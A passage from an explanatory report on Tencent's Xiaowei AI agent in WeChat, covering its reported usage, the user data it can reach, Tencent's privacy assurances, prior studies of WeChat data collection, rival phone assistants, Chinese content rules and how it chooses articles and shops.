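The test started very small. The technology writer 卫夕指北 asked around and found that fewer than ten of his nearly 10,000 WeChat contacts had Xiaowei. He thought this roughly matched another blogger's estimate of one million testers. Ten in 10,000 would be about 1.4 million of WeChat's users, which is close to that estimate, but one writer's contacts are not a fair sample.

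Stanciuc reported in June that Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter. Tencent missed that target, and its filing of 18 November still described Xiaowei as being in a grey test. The company had extended the test to more users and uses, and had tied Xiaowei more closely to mini programs and WeChat's shops to encourage purchases. The delay may have been partly deliberate, given Lau's case for starting small.

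On the same day, Zhang Jun, Tencent's public relations director, said that Xiaowei had reached 30 million daily users. He called this the first figure Tencent had given for it, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). WeChat has 1.449 billion monthly accounts, so Xiaowei's daily users are equal to about 2% of that number.

That percentage is a poor measure of Xiaowei's popularity, because most WeChat users may not have been able to open it. Tencent has not published how many people had access. The share using it daily would be 30% if 100 million people had access, a strong result for a new feature, but only 5% if 600 million did. The percentage also compares Xiaowei's daily users with WeChat's monthly accounts, which include accounts abroad. Counting Xiaowei's monthly users instead would give a larger share.

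The figure of 30 million users on an average day does give a minimum for how many people have access to Xiaowei. If the estimate of one million testers in June was about right, the test grew at least thirtyfold in five months. Xiaowei has also probably overtaken the separate Yuanbao app, which had just over 40 million users in a month. An assistant with 30 million daily users would normally have well over that number in a month.

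It is less clear what those 30 million people do with Xiaowei. Zhang did not define a daily user in the remarks 凤凰网 reported. A swipe to the right opens Xiaowei, so the count could include people who open it by accident, unless Tencent counts only people who ask it something. Someone who asks for a summary of Moments may count the same as someone who orders lunch, and Tencent has not said how many orders Xiaowei has placed.

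## What user data can the AI reach, and who controls what it says?

Xiaowei had to read the user's payment records to add up a month of transport spending in June. WeChat also holds private messages, friends' posts, and data on what people buy and which doctors they look up. The AI's access to this information varies by feature.

Search has the narrowest access to user data. Tencent said at launch that it leaves out chats and Moments, according to TechNode. That promise covers the material used to write the answer but not the user's question, which can be revealing, for example when someone types in their symptoms.

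The Yuanbao contact receives whatever a user sends it, which often includes other people's words. When someone forwards messages from a group chat for a summary, they decide on behalf of the whole group to share those messages with Yuanbao, and the other members may never find out.

Xiaowei can reach much more, because it works inside the app and can use what is on the screen.

### What Tencent has promised about Xiaowei

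On 15 September 2026, "WeChat AI privacy" became a trending topic on Weibo, a Chinese social network, amid posts accusing Xiaowei of spying on chats. A WeChat employee who posts as 客村小蒋 called the accusations false. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that Xiaowei can reach only what its user can view, so it can't see a Moments post that a friend has deleted. In a chat, it reads messages only after the user taps "Ask Xiaowei". It then takes the messages the user specified from the copy on the phone, and does not keep the originals after analysing them.

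A Tencent customer service representative went a little further when 界面新闻 (2026) asked about the same rumours in *AI助手小微偷看用户隐私？微信回应*, saying that Tencent neither saves the messages nor trains on them. But the representative said Xiaowei reads recent content from the current screen, while the employee had said it reads messages that the user picks out. In a busy group chat, these could be quite different amounts of text.

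According to Tencent's developer documentation, the language model runs on the company's servers. In November, Lau still spoke of moving some of the processing onto phones as a future step. Messages read from the phone are therefore presumably sent to Tencent to be summarised. The promise is about what happens to them afterwards, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

The limit on what Xiaowei can see also does little to restrict what the AI can learn about its own user, because most people can open years of their own chats, their payment history and hundreds of friends' posts. The limit should still stop Xiaowei from showing one person's secrets to another, which is an important protection.

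Customer service told 界面新闻 that users can turn off Xiaowei's memory in its settings, under "memory and privacy". With memory on, Xiaowei could discard a conversation about a friend's wedding and still remember the date. In the remarks 界面新闻 reported, neither the employee nor the customer service agent explained whether turning memory off also erases what Xiaowei has already stored.

These statements come from an employee and a customer service agent. They are decent evidence of Tencent's position in September, but a contract clause would be more useful to a user in a dispute.

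The English-language policy in WeChat's *Steps to Protect Your Privacy* applies only to people who registered with a phone number from outside mainland China. People with a mainland number are Weixin users and have separate guidelines. Xiaowei runs in Weixin, so the policy that a foreign reader is most likely to find does not cover it.

Tencent also has a general privacy policy for its services. The copy archived in August 2026 was still dated December 2021, before any of these AI products existed. It allows Tencent to use information from one service in another, for example to personalise content or advertisements, but Tencent commits to asking for consent again if it goes beyond the listed purposes. One of those purposes is improving its services, which could cover a good deal of AI development. Training on private messages would be harder to justify, because Tencent also promises in the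 policy to protect the secrecy of communications.

Chinese law also limits what providers can do with user data. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid providers from unlawfully keeping input that could identify a user and require them to handle deletion requests. Providers also need consent, or another legal basis, to train on personal information.

An order placed through Xiaowei also leaves data with the merchant. Mini program developers write their own privacy guidelines from a Weixin template, the *Mini Program User Privacy Protection Guidelines*. They must declare what data they collect and may process only what the mini program needs to function. Someone who wants to delete all the data from a coffee order would have to ask both Tencent and the coffee chain.

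### Suspicions about what it reads

介心 (2026), one of the first people to try Xiaowei, suspected that it had access to his private conversations. He wrote in *微信带着它更强的AI能力“小微”，正在向我们走来* on 20 June that it had suggested a question closely matching something from a private chat. He also sensed that it had access to what he had been reading and watching in WeChat.

In September, the employee supported the second suspicion when he said that Xiaowei bases its suggested questions partly on what people follow, browse and interact with in official accounts and Video Channels. This might also explain the first suspicion, since people tend to read about things they discuss with friends. One suggestion that fits a chat is weak evidence that Xiaowei read the chat, though 介心 could not rule that out.

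The evidence for limited access is also weak. 购机指南 (2026), in *微信原生AI助手“小微”灰测*, a post on the portal Sina, reported from a trial that the writing tool in Moments read only the draft on the screen and none of the user's earlier posts. But a tester can't see everything the app reads to produce its text. The finding also applies only to that tool, and in June Xiaowei itself had summarised two days of Moments posts for Caijing's reporter.

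Xiaowei's access to user data is still growing. By mid-September the test had spread to the desktop version of WeChat, which many people use at work. 界面新闻 described the agent finding and processing files and web pages there, as well as WeChat content. Tencent's assurances that week dealt mainly with chats and Moments, and would do little to calm an employer worried about a confidential spreadsheet.

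The test in which two friends' assistants talk to each other is also a problem, because one person's assistant passes information to the other's. 界面新闻 found that the exchange appears only inside Xiaowei and not in the friends' own chat, so users will have to check Xiaowei to see what their assistant shared.

### What researchers have measured

Two studies examined the data WeChat sends to Tencent, which is better evidence than assurances or impressions. Both came out before Xiaowei.

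Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, built tools to examine traffic between WeChat's Android app and its servers. Its report *Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem Explained* (2023) found that WeChat was logging what people did inside mini programs, although WeChat's privacy policy implied that only the mini programs' developers collected such data. Tencent had automatically enrolled every mini program in its analytics service, and neither users nor developers could opt out. Citizen Lab compared this to Google inserting its own tracking code into every app in its store.

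*What WeChat Knows* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how detailed the logs were. WeChat encrypts nearly all its traffic with its own system, MMTLS, so the usual tools for inspecting an app's traffic don't work. The researchers took the Android app apart, watched its functions run on a phone they controlled, and wrote software to decrypt what it sent. They then used 104 popular mini programs by hand, browsing, searching and editing profiles where they could.

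The researchers found detailed browsing data in 76% of the traffic records they decrypted. The share was 89.7% for 40 health-related mini programs, where the data could include information about a user's doctors. When the researchers viewed a pair of men's shoes in the shopping mini program Jingxi, WeChat received the shoes' name, their price of 1,675 yuan, a link to the picture, the time of the tap and the search that had led there. The researchers had searched for a marker phrase so they could recognise it in the data sent to Tencent.

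(They also found serious flaws in the inner of WeChat's two layers of encryption. The outer layer kept attackers from exploiting them, and Tencent committed to fixing them.)

WeChat's help page for international users, *Managing Your Weixin Services*, explains how to switch off mini programs, Channels and other services run from mainland China, after which Tencent clears the data "after a period of time". But this means giving up the service, so it doesn't resolve the researchers' complaint that nobody could use a mini program without the tracking.

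Neither study examined Xiaowei. The newest version of WeChat that Wang and colleagues tested dates from April 2024, more than two years before the agent appeared. Both teams used accounts with US phone numbers, while Xiaowei is in the mainland service. Traffic from a phone shows what data Tencent receives but not how Tencent uses it, so the studies cannot establish whether Xiaowei draws on these logs. The employee who explained Xiaowei's suggested questions mentioned official accounts and Video Channels, but not mini programs.

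The studies show that Tencent could already see much of what people did in other companies' mini programs before it had an agent. When Xiaowei orders a coffee, Tencent may therefore learn little new from the order itself. But a user who asks for "something mild, my stomach is bad today" has also given a reason for the order, which a log of taps would not contain.

### Other companies' assistants

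Tencent has been much stricter about letting other companies' AI into WeChat. On 30 April 2025, its WeChat Security Center warned that some tools claiming to manage chat records with AI were bypassing the app's security and taking data unlawfully, according to OECD's *WeChat Cracks Down on Third-Party AI Tools Accessing User Data* (2025). The warning mentioned fraud as well as loss of privacy.

Assistants built into phones raise a similar problem. *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险,手机智能助手应该怎么用?*, a report by the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), says that many of them take a screenshot, use a model to work out what is on it, and then tap the right button through the accessibility service that Android provides for people with disabilities. This doesn't require permission from the app on the screen. Experts told the newspaper that a hacked assistant could leak personal data or move money out of accounts. Its reporter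 found that some assistants asked permission to use the accessibility service, while others had it on by default, and a few offered no way to turn it off.

The best-known clash involved ByteDance's Doubao assistant. In December 2025, people using it on a ZTE phone reported that WeChat was logging them out, and within days ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate the app. WeChat said it had done nothing special and that the assistant's behaviour had probably triggered existing security checks. That is possible, because an assistant tapping through an app looks much like the automated abuse these checks are meant to catch. Even so, the result suited Tencent, which was planning its own agent.

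In June 2026, Tencent was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let their voice assistants send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls, according to a Yicai report cited in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026). Honor had already released the function on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could send WeChat messages before this, but Tencent had generally kept outside assistants from going deeper into the app.

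With an agreed connection, the phone's assistant can pass WeChat a command without taking screenshots and guessing where to tap, which addresses much of the security worry. But the functions in Chang's report cover only messages and calls. They don't include ordering food, booking a taxi or paying, the tasks Lau hopes to earn money from. Tencent began testing Xiaowei for those tasks about two weeks later.

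The main objection on competition grounds is that Tencent decides which assistants may operate WeChat and also owns one of them. Its security argument is less convincing because, as 卫夕指北 noticed in June, Xiaowei also handled many mini programs by reading the screen. Still, mini program owners have to join before Xiaowei can call their programs, whereas the assistants in the Legal Daily report don't ask anyone's permission. But a rival willing to ask would need Tencent's consent, which Tencent has an obvious reason to withhold. Tencent could partly meet the objection by publishing the security conditions for deeper access and holding Xiaowei to them as well.

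### Rules on what the AI may say

Chinese regulations limit what Tencent can let Xiaowei say. The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity, along with categories such as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it.

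These duties fall on whoever offers the service, so Tencent is responsible for Xiaowei's answers even when DeepSeek's model generates them. The measures exempt AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, though a test with 30 million daily users hardly qualifies.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025, requiring AI services to mark generated text, images, sound and video with hidden data in the file and, in some cases, a visible notice. People who publish AI-generated content online are also supposed to declare it. In Moments, a friend may take a birthday message drafted by Xiaowei as a personal one. A small label would show that AI drafted it, which could be awkward and might well put people off using the feature.

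WeChat was censoring political content long before it had generative AI. Citizen Lab's 2023 explanation cites earlier research which found that Tencent had used private conversations entirely among North American accounts to train the political censorship system it applied in China. Tencent had not told the users, so the finding concerns privacy as much as censorship. It is a good reason to want stronger evidence than an employee's post about how Xiaowei treats chats.

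It reveals less about what Xiaowei will refuse to discuss, because a filter that blocks messages between people is a different system from a model that writes answers. DeepSeek's R1 is more relevant, since Tencent used it for search and the restrictions are partly in the model itself. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 because the original avoided subjects censored in China. But Tencent ran its own copy and could have added restrictions or, at least in principle, removed some.

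Search answers depend on their sources as well as on R1. An answer based on articles from official accounts can only be as open as the articles that have stayed online. If those articles are one-sided, even a model with no restrictions of its own would give a one-sided summary.

To find out who controls the answers, testers would need to ask WeChat's search, Yuanbao and Xiaowei the same sensitive questions several times each and compare the responses with those of the underlying models. The June trials of Xiaowei mostly covered errands, summaries and small tools, so they provide little evidence on this question.

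### Which articles and shops it recommends

Tencent's everyday choices about what to recommend will probably matter to most users more often than political limits. EMARKETER's *WeChat tests an AI assistant that could steer content discovery and interactions* raised this issue when the test began. Readers can scroll through a page of ranked search results, but Xiaowei writes one answer from a few sources, and most people will not look for the rest.

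When 介心 tried Xiaowei, it drew mainly on sources inside WeChat, taking text from official accounts, video from Video Channels and music from WeChat's own listening service. Writers who publish elsewhere are less likely to appear in its answers, while those who publish on WeChat may lose readers who are satisfied with the summary and don't open the article.

Users sometimes have more choice when they order from shops. 界面新闻 reported that when someone orders a drink from the tea chain Heytea, Xiaowei lets them choose between Heytea's own mini program and Meituan's. Heytea would presumably prefer its own, so that it doesn't have to share the sale with a delivery company. If the user doesn't name a brand, however, Xiaowei chooses the shop.

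Tencent could have good reasons for preferring one shop, such as distance, price or a reliable connection. Lau's proposed fee would add a commercial reason, and a user who sees only one suggestion may not notice the bias because there is nothing to compare it with. Users and merchants could judge whether a recommendation was fair only if Tencent clearly marked paid suggestions and told merchants how Xiaowei ranks them.
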